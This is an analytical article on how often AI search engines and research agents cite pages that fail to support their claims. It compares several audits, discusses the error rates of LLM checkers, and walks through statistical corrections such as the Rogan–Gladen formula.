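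The averages combine very different scores on individual datasets. GauntletScore gets 91% on REVEAL, which tests steps in chains of reasoning, but only 60% on ExpertQA, where domain experts wrote the questions. GPT-4 got 59% on ExpertQA in 2024. On ClaimVerify, the dataset that draws on Liu and colleagues' audit, GauntletScore gets 77.5%. The best score in 2024 was 77.4%, from a MiniCheck classifier with 355 million parameters, so there has been almost no progress since then on answers from AI search engines.

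Leung, Lumer and colleagues (2026), in *Do You Need a Frontier Model as a Citation Verifier?*, tested eight newer models as LLM judges. They generated a long report on 25 subjects and planted errors in about 60% of its claims. One altered claim calls the Taylor series a finite sum, while the cited calculus textbook says it is infinite. The judges rejected about 86% of the subtlest changes and nearly all claims that stated the opposite of the truth, but they also rejected between 18% and 47% of the good citations.

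Kappa ranged from 0.58 to 0.70, and the differences in F1 were within the margin of error, although the most expensive judge cost 49 times as much as the cheapest. Similar scores can still hide very different judges. These are the counts that the published rates imply for the two judges that rejected the fewest and the most good citations:

| | GPT-5.4-mini | GPT-OSS-120B |
|---|---|---|
| Good citations rejected | 21 of 115 | 54 of 115 |
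| Bad citations accepted | 71 of 509 | 12 of 509 |
| F1 for "supported" | 0.67 | 0.65 |
| Balanced accuracy | 84% | 75% |

Leung and colleagues conclude that judges mainly err by being too strict. That fits GPT-OSS-120B, but GPT-5.4-mini and two other judges accepted more citations overall than they should have. The test is also limited by its use of a single report and by its labels, which six models voted on before a person reviewed them. Two of those six models were also being tested as judges.

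A checker can also correctly judge whether a source supports a sentence and still disagree with people about whether the citation is good. In *CiteEval* (Xu, Qi and colleagues, 2025), three people rated the citations of each sentence from 1 to 5, considering whether the sources were credible or redundant and whether the system had retrieved a better one. In one example, an answer cites the script of a science-fiction film for the concept of inertia. The script supports the sentence, but a physics book would be a better source.

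The TRUE classifier's verdicts had a correlation of only 0.41 with these ratings, where 1 is a perfect match. GPT-4o reached 0.61 when it judged support, probably at least partly because of better reading. It reached 0.73 as part of a method that used the fuller criteria and all retrieved passages. That further gain comes from judging something broader than support, so not all of TRUE's shortfall can fairly be counted as error.

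### Disputed labels

In *Verifying the Verifiers*, Seo, Han and colleagues (2025) examined whether the human labels were right. They had four language models check 1,749 claims from 14 datasets, including the 11 in LLM-AggreFact. If a model's verdict contradicted the human label and its explanation passed three automatic reviews, two of the authors read the case. Of the 344 cases they read, the label was wrong in 117 and debatable in 159, and the model was clearly wrong in only 68.

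In one debatable case, the verdict depends on knowing that "Red Devils" is a nickname for Manchester United. Rounding also creates debatable cases. If a document gives 1000.3 and the claim gives 1000, the right verdict depends on how exact the number has to be.

Cleaning the labels changed the ranking of the checkers. With the original labels, the 7-billion-parameter MiniCheck came second of nine with a macro-F1 of 73.4%, just ahead of OpenAI's reasoning model o1 with 72.7%. After Seo and colleagues corrected the wrong labels and removed the debatable claims, o1 scored 85.4% and moved to second, while MiniCheck scored 81.2% and dropped to fifth. With nine worked examples in its prompt, o1 reached 88.7%.

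The ExpertQA sample had 50 supported and 50 unsupported claims before cleaning, and 57 and 29 after. On the cleaned sample, MiniCheck had a macro-F1 of 79%, although checkers barely beat guessing on the full dataset. Before any of this, Seo and colleagues had used a language model to filter out claims that nobody could verify, which also made the sample easier.

The cleaning probably makes the models look somewhat better than they are, because nobody reviewed the labels that all four models agreed with. Seo and colleagues also warn that their figure of 16% wrong or debatable labels does not apply to the full datasets, because they filtered and rebalanced the claims first.

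TREC, a series of evaluations of search technology, compared people's judgments with a model's on many more citations in its 2024 track on retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), which means writing an answer from retrieved documents. *Support Evaluation for the TREC 2024 RAG Track* (Thakur, Pradeep and colleagues, 2025) reports that GPT-4o and assessors from the US standards institute NIST judged nearly 11,000 pairs of a sentence and a cited passage from 45 submissions. They rated whether the passage gave the sentence full, partial or no support.

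When the assessors labeled pairs without seeing GPT-4o's labels, they and GPT-4o chose the same label 56% of the time. GPT-4o was more lenient, finding no support in 18% of the pairs, compared with 35% for the assessors. On another set of questions, the assessors saw GPT-4o's label before choosing their own, and agreement rose to 72%. Some of that increase may be because they went along with GPT-4o's suggestion.

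Some of the mismatches may be the assessors' errors rather than GPT-4o's. Thakur and colleagues had another person judge 537 of the disputed pairs from scratch. For pairs that the assessors had also judged from scratch, this person agreed with GPT-4o 51% of the time and with the original assessor 31% of the time.

Some of the assessors' mistakes are easy to see. One assessor found no support for a sentence saying that Taylor Swift and Joe Jonas were both 19 when they dated, although the cited passage gives those ages. For a sentence about Swift and Harry Styles, an assessor found full support in a passage that offers none. Thakur and colleagues suspect that people sometimes rely on what they already know about a subject.

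Despite these disagreements, GPT-4o and the assessors ranked the submissions similarly. Kendall's tau, which is 1 for identical rankings and 0 for unrelated ones, was above 0.79. If there were no ties, they put about nine out of ten pairs of submissions in the same order. A judge can therefore be good enough to compare systems even if its verdicts on individual sentences are unreliable.

Two smaller studies found better agreement. In both, the AI judges agreed with people about as well as people agreed with each other. In *Auditing the Reliability of Multimodal Generative Search* (2026), two people agreed on 43 of 49 claims, or 88%. On larger samples, Gemini 3 Flash matched one of them 90% of the time and the other 95%, while GPT-5.2 matched them 82% and 94%. *FACTUM* (2026) reports a kappa of 0.71 between two people and 0.68 between people and a judge based on Llama 3.1.

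A rough calculation shows how much human disagreement can lower a checker's score. Suppose that every claim has a correct label and that each person finds it with probability *p*, independently of everyone else. Two people then agree if both are right or both are wrong. In Liu and colleagues' audit, any two people agreed 82% of the time, which gives:

$$p^2 + (1-p)^2 = 0.82 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p = 0.9$$

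Even a perfect checker would match one person's labels only 90% of the time. (Against the majority of three people, it would reach 97%.) If a checker with true accuracy *q* matches one person 80% of the time, then:

$$0.9\,q + 0.1\,(1-q) = 0.8 \quad\Rightarrow\quad q = 0.875$$

On these assumptions, a checker that seems to be wrong about one claim in five is really wrong about one in eight. The assumptions are generous, because a claim that is hard for one reader is usually hard for others, and some claims have no correct label. A mismatch with a human label is better evidence of an error if several people discussed the case and agreed on the label.

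### Causes of error

Missed details are the most common cause of errors. Li and colleagues sorted 321 of GPT-3.5's errors by hand and found that 66% came from details the model had overlooked, misread or failed to put together. A checker that misses a detail in the claim is too lenient, because it accepts partial support as full support. In one example, the claim is that a man was an important member of the Party and then became a traitor. The source describes a Party leader who fell out of favor with the regime, and GPT-3.5 treated the two as equivalent. Thakur and colleagues found that GPT-4o sometimes ignored the end of a sentence, or chose "partial support" when the passage was merely about the same theme.

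A checker that looks for matching digits can accept the right number with the wrong unit, and it can reject a correct number that the source gives in another form. One claim in AttributionBench is that Ireland last qualified for the World Cup in 2002. According to the source, 2026 will be 24 years after Ireland's last appearance in the finals. GPT-3.5 rejected the claim. Li and colleagues classify the case as a human labeling error because they thought the excerpt could not support the claim. But 2026 minus 24 is 2002, so the annotator who accepted the claim was right.

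Tables are harder still, because the unit may be in a column heading and the year in a row. Suppose Brinmouth's harbour authority lists "48" under "Passengers (thousands)". A checker that misses the heading will reject the correct claim that there were 48,000 passengers, and may accept the claim that there were 48. CoverBench, one of the datasets that Seo and colleagues added, includes financial tables and other structured data. MiniCheck had a macro-F1 of about 60% on it, while o1 with worked examples scored over 75%.

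Checkers that look for all the evidence in one place are too strict with claims that combine several pages. For example, one article may say that computers execute programs, and another that a program is a set of instructions in a programming language. The claim that computers execute instructions in a programming language needs both articles. On Hover, a dataset of claims that need several Wikipedia articles, MiniCheck scored about 75% and o1 over 85%. Seo and colleagues trained a small model on 25,000 synthetic claims of this kind, which raised its score from 76% to 81% on Hover and from 59% to 66% on CoverBench.

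Missing context also tends to make checkers too strict. In 27% of the errors that Li and colleagues studied, the annotators could see the whole web page and the earlier claims in the answer, while GPT-3.5 had only an excerpt and a single claim. Giving GPT-3.5 the question and the full answer didn't help, because it then rejected some supported claims for not answering the question.

On long pages, a checker can overlook the one relevant sentence and wrongly reject the claim. A checker that scores each passage separately can also accept a claim because of a chance match. *GauntletScore* reports its largest gains on the longest documents. On summaries of CNN articles, the full system scored 76%, while its two readers alone scored 67% and 66%.

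A checker that relies on its own knowledge is too lenient toward true claims that the source doesn't support. For example, annotators labeled the claim that Kellie Pickler won season 16 of "Dancing with the Stars" unsupported because the source excerpt gives only her surname. That label seems harsh, since the excerpt's title names the show and the season. GPT-3.5 accepted the claim and added that Kellie Pickler did indeed win. Such a checker can also be too strict when the cited page is wrong, for example if it rejects "Bonn is the capital" although the page says so. One way to test for reliance on its own knowledge is to remove the evidence and see whether the verdict changes, as *Evaluating and Improving Evidence-Grounded Fact-Checking in LLMs via Multi-Round Evidence Ablation* (2026) does with language models.

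Judges can be too strict or too lenient overall, depending on the model and the prompt. In 2024, GPT-4 and GPT-4o were too lenient when given fairly simple instructions. In the multimodal study, GPT-5.2 rejected 12 claims that one annotator had accepted, probably because its instructions included a separate label for overstated claims.

Errors in opposite directions partly cancel out when an audit adds up the verdicts. In *LLMpedia* (2026), an LLM judge labeled 33 claims as supported, 33 as refuted and 33 as lacking evidence. An expert reviewed these verdicts and arrived at 37, 24 and 38, so the number of supported claims changed little. But if a judge errs mostly in one direction, the total can be far off. Where people found 20% of claims unsupported, the invented checker from the first table would report 22%. With the error rates from Leung and colleagues' test, GPT-5.4-mini would report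 32% and GPT-OSS-120B 57%. Careful auditors therefore also have people label a sample.

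## How often do AI search answers cite pages that do not support them?

In 2026, three teams checked the citations in Google's AI Overviews, the AI-written summaries above its search results. Their estimates of the share of claims that the cited pages fail to support were 11%, 33% and 53%. Estimates from audits of other AI search engines since 2023 vary even more. Much of the spread comes from the questions each team asked, which text it compared with the claims, and how strict its checker was, though the engines also differ.

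### Audits from 2023 to 2025

In a test of four AI search engines in February and March 2023, Liu and colleagues found that, on average, citations fully supported 51.5% of sentences, and 74.5% of citations supported their sentence. They gave each engine 1,450 queries, including old Google searches, how-to questions, new posts from a Reddit forum, and essay questions from the entrance exam of All Souls College, Oxford. Thirty-four human raters read the answers and the cited pages, without an automatic checker.

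| Engine | Citation recall | Citation precision |
|---|---|---|
| Perplexity | 68.7% | 72.7% |
| NeevaAI | 67.6% | 72.0% |
| Bing Chat | 58.7% | 89.5% |
| YouChat | 11.1% | 63.6% |

The often-quoted recall of 51.5% is an average that matches none of these engines individually. It is lowered by YouChat, which frequently gave no citations, and without YouChat the average is 65%. Recall also varied with the type of question, and was 63.4% for Google searches with a short answer on Wikipedia but 44.3% for the All Souls questions, which usually have no ready-made answer on any page.

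Bing Chat's high precision came partly from copying. When asked whether cooperation or competition drives the evolution of society, it copied sentences about biological evolution and cited them accurately. Of the four systems, raters found Bing Chat's answers the least helpful and YouChat's the most helpful. Liu and colleagues report a correlation of −0.96 between precision and helpfulness, but it is based on only four averages, and the helpfulness scores ranged only from 4.34 to 4.62 out of 5.

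Human raters are slow, so later teams mostly used language models. *How well do LLMs cite relevant medical references?* (Wu, Wu and colleagues, 2024) used GPT-4 to write 1,200 medical questions based on pages from the Mayo Clinic, the doctors' reference UpToDate, and a Reddit forum. A program called SourceCheckup compared each claim in a response with every source the response listed, and the claim passed if at least one source supported it.

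When GPT-4 used web search, the pages it cited supported 69.4% of its claims. For four models without search, the figure was only 14% to 42%, partly because many of the web addresses they gave did not work. As a checker, GPT-4 agreed with the majority of three doctors on 88% of 284 test pairs, slightly more often than the doctors agreed with each other. Support again varied widely with the source of the question. With search, the cited pages supported every claim in about 80% of responses to the Mayo Clinic questions, compared with about 30% for the Reddit questions. The published version, *An Automated Framework for Assessing How Well LLMs Cite Relevant Medical References* (Wu, Wu and colleagues, 2025), tested the newer GPT-4o with search and also found about 30% of claims unsupported.

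*DeepTRACE* (Venkit, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) tested You.com, Perplexity and Bing's chatbot in August 2025 on 303 questions. More than half were on debated topics, and these were often slanted, such as "Why can alternative energy effectively not replace fossil fuels?" Depending on the engine, 23% to 47% of the relevant claims had no support in any page the engine listed, and 40% to 68% of citations led to a page that supported the claim. GPT-5 with web search did worse, with 59% of claims unsupported and 31% of citations leading to a supporting page. Results for the research agents in the study varied even more. Sometimes an engine listed a supporting page but linked the claim to a different one, so a reader who clicked the link would not have found the evidence. The study's LLM judge had a correlation of 0.62 with human labels on 100 test cases, so small differences between the engines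 mean little.

*News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025) found significant sourcing problems in 31% of 2,709 AI answers to news questions. The European Broadcasting Union (EBU), an association of public broadcasters, ran the study with the BBC. Journalists at 22 broadcasters in 18 countries rated answers from the free versions of four assistants. Gemini had significant sourcing problems in 72% of its answers, ChatGPT in 24%, and Copilot and Perplexity in 15% each.

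In one case, Radio France asked Gemini whether Elon Musk had made a Nazi salute. Gemini repeated jokes from a Radio France satire as if they were news and linked to a Telegraph video that contained none of them. Each broadcaster had asked the assistants to use its material where possible, which may have encouraged false attributions. The broadcasters also have a dispute with AI companies over the use of their journalism, so they weren't neutral raters. But any resulting bias would apply to all four assistants and can't easily explain why Gemini did so much worse.

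The 31% is a share of whole answers, including those without any sources, so it is not comparable with the 30% of claims that SourceCheckup found unsupported. In March 2025, the Tow Center for Digital Journalism at Columbia University tested whether AI search engines could identify news articles from excerpts. This differs from testing whether citations support an answer, because an engine can fail to identify an article and still cite pages that support what it writes.

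### Three audits of Google's AI Overviews

For 40 days in March and April 2026, Xu and colleagues searched Google for whatever was trending. Their 55,393 queries produced 7,583 overviews, and they could check 98,020 claims in 7,491 of them. The cited pages did not support 11.0% of the claims:

- 7.0% were absent from the pages.
- 2.7% contradicted a page.
- 1.4% had pages both for and against them.

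For example, one overview said Artemis II orbits the Moon, but a page it cited said the spacecraft would loop around the Moon without entering orbit.

Roughly half the queries were about sports. News sites cover trending subjects heavily, which probably helps Google find pages that contain the answer.

Oumi, the maker of HallOumi, did its audit at the request of the New York Times. *Oumi’s Study Finds 50% of AI Overviews Untrustworthy* (Webb, 2026) describes the method. Oumi searched Google for the questions in SimpleQA, an OpenAI test with over 4,000 short factual questions, such as the year Yo-Yo Ma entered the Classical Music Hall of Fame. GPT-5 compared each overview with the known answer, and an unreleased version of HallOumi checked its claims against the sources.

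In February 2026, Oumi could assess 1,609 overviews containing 4,876 claims. The sources supported 67% of the claims. About 91% of the overviews had the right answer, but only 39% were both right and fully supported.

Oumi sells tools for building AI models, including checkers like HallOumi, and Webb's article advertises them. A high error rate at Google is good publicity for Oumi. That doesn't make the result wrong, but outsiders could not rerun the checker because it was unreleased. Oumi's own test was small, with people finding no false positives and about 3% false negatives on 25 overviews with correct answers.

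Google spokesman Ned Adriance rejected the audit, saying "This study has serious holes" in the Times report, available as the Miami Herald's *How accurate are Google's AI overviews?* He objected that SimpleQA contains wrong answers and doesn't reflect what people search for. Wrong answers in SimpleQA could distort the 91% and 39% figures, but not the 67% figure, because whether a claim is supported depends only on the claim and its sources.

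The objection about unrealistic searches is more serious. The Decoder's *Google's AI Overviews are correct nine out of ten times, study finds* points out that OpenAI built SimpleQA from questions that at least one AI model had failed. Webb replies that Gemini models score about the same on Google's cleaned-up version of the test. That is a fair answer to the complaint about errors in the test, but the cleaned-up questions are no closer to ordinary searches.

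For *Does the Citation Matter?* (2026), Agnoli, Barna and colleagues searched Google in September 2026 for 3,611 questions from HealthBench, OpenAI's collection of realistic health conversations. The questions were long for a search engine, with a median of 31 words, and many combined several messages from one conversation. Google still returned an AI overview for 96% of them.

The team treated each paragraph or bullet point of an overview as one statement and used HallOumi's public classifier to check it against only the pages it linked to. The classifier rated 47.1% of the 12,175 statements it could score as supported. In one unsupported case, a parent asked whether to call a doctor after a child had bumped their head. The overview included advice to keep the child awake, which was not on any of the cited pages.

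### Correcting for the checker's errors

Agnoli and colleagues had people judge 100 of the statements to see how often HallOumi was wrong:

| | HallOumi: supported | HallOumi: unsupported | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| People: supported | 51 | 16 | 67 |
| People: unsupported | 3 | 30 | 33 |
| Total | 54 | 46 | 100 |

HallOumi's verdicts differed from people's in 19 cases and were stricter in 16 of them. Its sensitivity was 76.1% (51/67) and specificity was 90.9% (30/33).

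These two rates are enough to estimate the true share of supported statements, *π*, from the share that the checker reports, *p*. The checker's positive verdicts consist of the supported statements it rightly accepts and the unsupported ones it wrongly accepts:

$$p = \pi \cdot \text{sensitivity} + (1 - \pi)(1 - \text{specificity})$$

Solving for *π* gives a formula that Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published in 1978 for medical screening tests, which also miss some cases and raise some false alarms:

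$$\pi = \frac{p + \text{specificity} - 1}{\text{sensitivity} + \text{specificity} - 1} = \frac{0.471 + 0.909 - 1}{0.761 + 0.909 - 1} = 0.567$$

If 567 of 1,000 statements had support, HallOumi would classify about 432 of those as supported, along with about 39 of the other 433. The total of 471 matches HallOumi's reported rate of 47.1%.

The corrected figure of 56.7% has a 95% confidence interval of 45.3% to 68.6%, much wider than the uncorrected figure's interval of 46.1% to 48.2%. The uncorrected interval is narrow because HallOumi checked 12,175 statements. The correction adds uncertainty because it relies on estimates of HallOumi's error rates from just 100 statements, only 33 of which people had judged unsupported.

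People found support for 67% of the hand-checked statements, well above 56.7%. The sample happened to contain a larger share of well-supported statements than the full set, since HallOumi also accepted more of it (54% instead of 47.1%). The formula adjusts for that, but it assumes that HallOumi's error rates are the same everywhere and that the human verdicts are always right. Two people split the statements between them, so only one person judged each statement. Trained readers often disagree about support, so the real uncertainty is probably larger than the interval shows.

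### Why the estimates differ

The three audits of AI Overviews differ in almost every part of their design:

| | Xu and colleagues | Webb (Oumi) | Agnoli and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Date in 2026 | March–April | February | September |
| Queries | Trending searches | Hard factual questions | Long health questions |
| Unit | Single claims | Claims, about three per overview | Paragraphs and bullet points |
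| Source text | Full text of all cited pages | Passages that Google's links highlight | Full text of pages linked from the statement |
| Checker | Grok 4.1 Fast | HallOumi++ | HallOumi classifier |
| Unsupported | 11.0% | 33% | 52.9% (43.3% after correction) |

Differences in method probably account for much of the gap. The difficulty of health questions does not seem to explain it, because health had the highest support of the 19 categories Xu and colleagues tested, at 94.8% of claims, although they had only 74 health overviews. Agnoli and colleagues point to their more complex questions and the different checker. Within their own data, however, complexity made little difference. Support was 49.9% for short, single-message questions and 52.2% for the questions they rated least complex. Short HealthBench questions may still differ from trending health searches in other ways.

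HallOumi's strictness accounts for about ten points of it, going by the correction. The choice of pages also matters. Xu and colleagues pooled all the pages that an overview cites. Agnoli and colleagues wanted to know whether a link supports the statement it is attached to, so they ignored the other pages. They didn't report how many of the failed statements would have passed with all pages included. The results of Venkit and colleagues suggest that the difference can be considerable. For GPT-5 with web search, some listed page supported 41% of the relevant claims, but only 31% of the citations led to a supporting page. (The first figure counts claims and the second counts citations, so the comparison is rough.)

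Oumi used all of an overview's sources, but only the short passages that Google's links highlight, because Google presents those passages as its sources. Webb concedes that Google's model may also have used other parts of the pages, or pages it never listed. A highlighted passage can easily lack a detail that is elsewhere on the page, like the year in the example of Brinmouth's ferry passengers, so 67% is probably too low an estimate of the share of claims that the full pages support.

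The size of the unit being checked has a less predictable effect. A paragraph contains more facts than a single claim, so it has more ways to fail. But Agnoli and colleagues passed a statement if at least half of its factual sentences had support, so a two-sentence bullet point could pass with one sentence unsupported. Xu and colleagues were also lenient, because they accepted vague support.

An error about the Bob Marley Museum in Jamaica shows how these rules can lead to opposite verdicts. In one of Oumi's searches, an overview said that Marley's home became a museum in 1987, but it opened on May 11, 1986. The overview linked to a Facebook page with no date, a travel blog with an inexact date, and a Wikipedia article that gave both 1986 and 1987. As with the release year of "Good Grief", Xu and colleagues' judge would probably call the claim ambiguous and so unsupported, while Agnoli and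 colleagues' checker could accept it if the overview had attached the Wikipedia link to that claim. Oumi's verdict would depend on which of the two years was in the highlighted passage.

Each team also left out material that it could not read. Xu and colleagues excluded social media pages that make up about 14% of the links. Of the claims that their judge labeled absent or contradicted, 5,658 come from overviews with at least one such link. If the missing pages supported all of these claims, the unsupported share would fall from 11.0% to about 5.3%. That is an extreme assumption, since a Facebook post that supports a claim doesn't remove a contradiction with another page. Pages that changed before the crawler reached them also make Google look worse than it is. In the climate category, which consists largely of weather searches, only 48% of claims passed.

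Agnoli and colleagues used a different exclusion rule. They counted a statement as supported if a readable page supported it, even if another linked page was unreadable. They dropped a statement if the readable pages did not support it and another page was unreadable. This removed 2,618 statements. The uncorrected support rate would be 39% if all of them were unsupported and 56% if all were supported.

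Another 4,996 factual statements had no link, and the team reported them separately. Counting them as failures, as Liu and colleagues would have done, lowers the support rate from 47.1% to 33%, or from 56.7% to 40% after correction. Both are below the 51.5% from 2023, but the questions and units differ too much for this to be evidence of a decline. Between the BBC's two rounds of news tests on the same four assistants, the share of answers with significant problems of any type fell from 51% to 37%.

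When people reviewed 100 verdicts from Xu and colleagues' checker, 20 for each of its five labels, they agreed with 98. That score may be suspiciously high, since the best checkers and even pairs of trained readers do clearly worse elsewhere. It may be partly because the annotators compared each claim with the references that Grok had matched to it, so they could have missed the same evidence that Grok missed.

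People agreed with all 60 negative verdicts they checked, which is good reason to trust the negative verdicts. The evidence is weaker for the positive verdicts, which are far more numerous. People disagreed with one of the 20 "clear" verdicts they checked, and with so few cases, the true error rate could be anywhere from almost zero to about a quarter. If one in ten of the "clear" claims lacked support, the unsupported share would be nearly 20% instead of 11%.

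The figures can differ this much without any of the teams having made a serious mistake, because the teams used different kinds of questions and checked for support in different ways. The pages cited for a trending search, taken together, contain most of the answer's claims, while the page linked next to a statement in an answer to a detailed health question fails to support it about four times in ten.

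### From claims to whole answers

Even when few claims are unsupported, a large share of answers can contain at least one. If each claim has support with probability *p*, independently of the others, the probability that all *n* claims in an answer have support is *p*<sup>*n*</sup>. If 11% of claims are unsupported and an overview makes 13 claims, that probability is 0.89<sup>13</sup>, or 22%, so 78% of such overviews would contain at least one unsupported claim.

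The actual results are better:

| Audit | Claims supported | Claims per answer | Fully supported answers if independent | Fully supported answers found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wu and colleagues, GPT-4 with search | 69.4% | 6.2 | 10% | 54% |
| Webb (Oumi) | 67% | 3.0 | 30% | At least 39% |
| Xu and colleagues | 89.0% | 13.1 | 22% | 42% |

(Oumi's figure is a minimum because Webb doesn't report how many of the wrong answers were fully supported.)

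Unsupported claims cluster, so it is a poor assumption that each claim in an answer fails independently of the others. Most of an answer's claims will be unsupported if the search finds the wrong pages, and most will be supported if it finds one page with all the facts. In 64 of the overviews Xu and colleagues studied, no claim had support. If claims failed independently, this would be practically impossible for an overview of 13 claims.

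In the test of GPT-4 with search, over 20% of the responses had no sources, so every claim in them failed. This explains a good part of the gap between 10% and 54%. Suppose exactly 20% of responses had no sources and the rest contained all the supported claims. The support rate in the rest would then be 0.694/0.8, or about 87%. With 6.2 claims each, about 42% of those responses would be fully supported, which is 33% of all responses. Differences in length also help explain the gap, because an answer with two claims is far more likely to be fully supported than one with ten.

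Audits should therefore count fully supported answers directly instead of calculating them from the rate per claim. Even a direct count is accurate only if it covers every claim. Annotators who checked 100 of Xu and colleagues' overviews found 273 facts that the extraction step had missed, compared with 1,379 claims it had extracted. Some overviews counted as fully supported therefore probably contain an unsupported fact that nobody tested.

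The choice between the two rates can also change which audit looks worse. Oumi found 33% of claims unsupported, three times the 11% that Xu and colleagues found. The shares of fully supported overviews are much closer. Xu and colleagues found 42%, and Oumi's figure must lie between 39% and 48%, because wrong answers make up only 9% of its overviews. The overviews in Oumi's audit were much shorter, so each had fewer claims that could be unsupported.

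Shares of answers are also easy to misreport if the group they refer to gets lost. According to the Miami Herald reprint, correct answers were "ungrounded" 37% of the time in October 2025, when Google used Gemini 2, and 56% of the time in February 2026, after the switch to Gemini 3. The Decoder repeats both figures. But they seem to be shares of *all* answers, and they come from a much smaller set than the 4,326 searches that the article mentions. Webb compares the two models on the 158 queries for which Oumi had usable overviews from both rounds:

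| | Gemini 2 | Gemini 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Correct and fully supported | 52% | 38% |
| Correct, with an unsupported claim | 37% | 56% |
| Incorrect | 11% | 6% |

The 37% and 56% are shares of all answers, including incorrect ones, because each column adds up to 100%. As shares of correct answers, they are 42% (37/89) and 60% (56/94). In Oumi's full set for Gemini 3, 842 of 1,472 correct answers, or 57%, lacked full support, so the article is right that more than half did. The increase from Gemini 2 to Gemini 3 is less certain. With 158 queries, the 19-point rise has a margin of error of roughly 11 points either way, if one treats the two rounds as separate samples.

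## Are citations in long reports by research agents more reliable?

Citations from research agents aren't consistently more accurate than those from ordinary AI search engines, though the agents read and cite far more. In a 2025 test, Perplexity's research agent cited more accurately than the company's ordinary search models, Google's did about as well as its own, and OpenAI's did worse. Research agents scored much lower in later tests, partly because those tests paired links with sentences differently.

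### What changes in a long report

A short search-backed answer usually comes from one model that can see the search results as it writes, but research agents often divide the work. *Who is the Agent to Blame?* (Hirsch, Wan and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual roles in open-source systems. A searcher compresses the pages it finds into summaries and snippets, a researcher turns these into notes with citations, and an orchestrator assembles the notes into a report.

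They compare this to a game of telephone. Suppose the searcher finds that Brinmouth's ferry terminal served 48,000 passengers in June 2025. The researcher's note leaves out the month, and the orchestrator then writes that the terminal serves 48,000 passengers a year. The link still leads to the harbour authority's page, which is real and on topic but doesn't support the annual figure.

The reports are also long. In *Self-Consistency of Entity Sets and Citations in a Deep Research System*, Pykälä and Kaski (2026) collected ten reports from Google's research agent. They had a median of about 5,300 words and 79 different web addresses.

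### Research agents against search models

*DeepResearch Bench* (Du, Xu and colleagues, 2025) tested research agents and ordinary search models with the same checker. Experts from 22 fields wrote 100 research tasks, half in Chinese and half in English. Gemini 2.5 Flash extracted each cited statement with its link, merged statements that cited the same page for the same fact, and judged whether the page supported the statement. Citation accuracy is the share of statement-page pairs in which the page supports the statement, calculated for each report and then averaged across reports.

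| Company | Accuracy, search models | Accuracy, research agent | Supported citations per answer, search models | Supported citations per report, research agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 85–88% | 78% | 4–5 | 41 |
| Google | 82% | 81% | 31–33 | 111 |
| Perplexity | 39–79% | 90% | 8–15 | 31 |

Two Claude models with search did best, at 94%, but the test included no Claude research agent.

Even at the same accuracy, a longer report contains more unsupported citations. Going by the averages, a report from OpenAI's agent had about 12 unsupported citations out of 52, and one from Google's had about 25 out of 137. An answer from OpenAI's GPT-4o search model had only five or six citations in total, and fewer than one of them was unsupported.

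The checker's errors probably don't change these results much. On 100 pairs, it accepted 96% of those that people had accepted and rejected 92% of those that people had rejected. Correcting for these error rates with the Rogan–Gladen formula raises the 78% for OpenAI's agent to about 80% and the 90% for Perplexity's to about 93%.

### Working links and unsupported facts

In May 2026, Onweller and colleagues, who work at the consulting firm PwC, published much lower scores. They ran 14 models in a research agent of their own, on questions from DeepResearch Bench and from BrowseComp, a test with facts that are hard to find on the web. Each citation went through three tests:

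- The link works if the page opens.
- The page is relevant if an LLM judge finds that it covers the same topic as the claim.
- The facts match if an LLM judge finds that the page supports the specific facts, numbers and dates.

Here are eight of the 14 models:

| Model | Link works | Page is relevant | Facts match |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 99% | 96% | 77% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 99% | 91% | 69% |
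| GPT-5.2 | 98% | 92% | 59% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 97% | 84% | 54% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 94% | 81% | 49% |
| GPT-5.4 | 100% | 94% | 48% |
| GPT-5 Mini | 99% | 87% | 39% |
| OSS-120B | 84% | 69% | 24% |

For the 11 models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, at least 94% of links worked and at least 80% of pages were relevant, but the facts matched the cited page in only 39% to 77% of cases, with a median of 54%. A reader who only glances at the linked pages would therefore notice few of the problems. The three open models produced a cited report for only 17% to 40% of the questions.

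Onweller and colleagues suggest that models that cite more are less accurate, pointing to GPT-5 Mini, which had the most cited passages (1,272) and a low score. In Du and colleagues' results, however, Google's agent had nearly three times as many supported citations per report as OpenAI's and was slightly more accurate.

The sample also seems to be smaller than stated. The paper reports 130 questions, but success rates such as 83.3% and 96.7% are impossible with 130. They fit 30 questions, or a multiple of 30. GPT-5 Mini's 1,272 passages would come to about 42 per report with 30 questions, which is plausible for a long report, but fewer than ten with 130.

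### Why 39–77% and 78–90% can both be right

Much of the gap between the two studies probably comes from how they pair links with text. Suppose a paragraph has four sentences and one link at the end, and the page supports only the last two. Onweller and colleagues' parser applies the link to all four sentences, so the paragraph scores 50%. If the model that Du and colleagues used assigns the link to only the last two, the score is 100%.

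When Hirsch and colleagues tested Nvidia's open-source agent AI-Q on 50 tasks from DeepResearch Bench, its citation precision was 88% but its citation recall was 65%, so the choice of measure can matter a lot. Du and colleagues' accuracy score resembles precision because it leaves out sentences without a citation. Onweller and colleagues' score is partly a measure of recall because it includes uncited sentences that come before a link.

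Onweller and colleagues' judge may also have had too little text. For the relevance test, they cut each page to its first 5,000 characters, or roughly 800 words. They don't mention a cut for the factual test, but their pseudocode passes the same page text to both. If the cut applied to both, any fact that appeared only further down the page would have counted as unsupported. The judge also had to fail every uncertain case.

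Du and colleagues tested commercial products in April and May 2025, while Onweller and colleagues tested newer models in an agent they had built. Onweller and colleagues reviewed 50 to 100 of their judge's verdicts by hand but don't report error rates, so their scores can't be corrected as those of Du and colleagues can.

The 39–77% figure probably underestimates how often a page supports the statement its link was meant for. The 78–90% figure leaves out everything without a link, so it overestimates how much of a report a reader could confirm.

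### Does more searching make citations worse?

Onweller and colleagues also varied how many tool calls, such as searches, two models could make. The share of citations with matching facts fell for both:

| Maximum tool calls | GPT-5.4 | Claude Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 79% | 80% |
| 10 | 46% | 74% |
| 30 | 43% | 69% |
| 50 | 38% | 61% |
| 70 | 36% | 62% |
| 100 | 37% | 59% |
| 150 | 17% | 58% |

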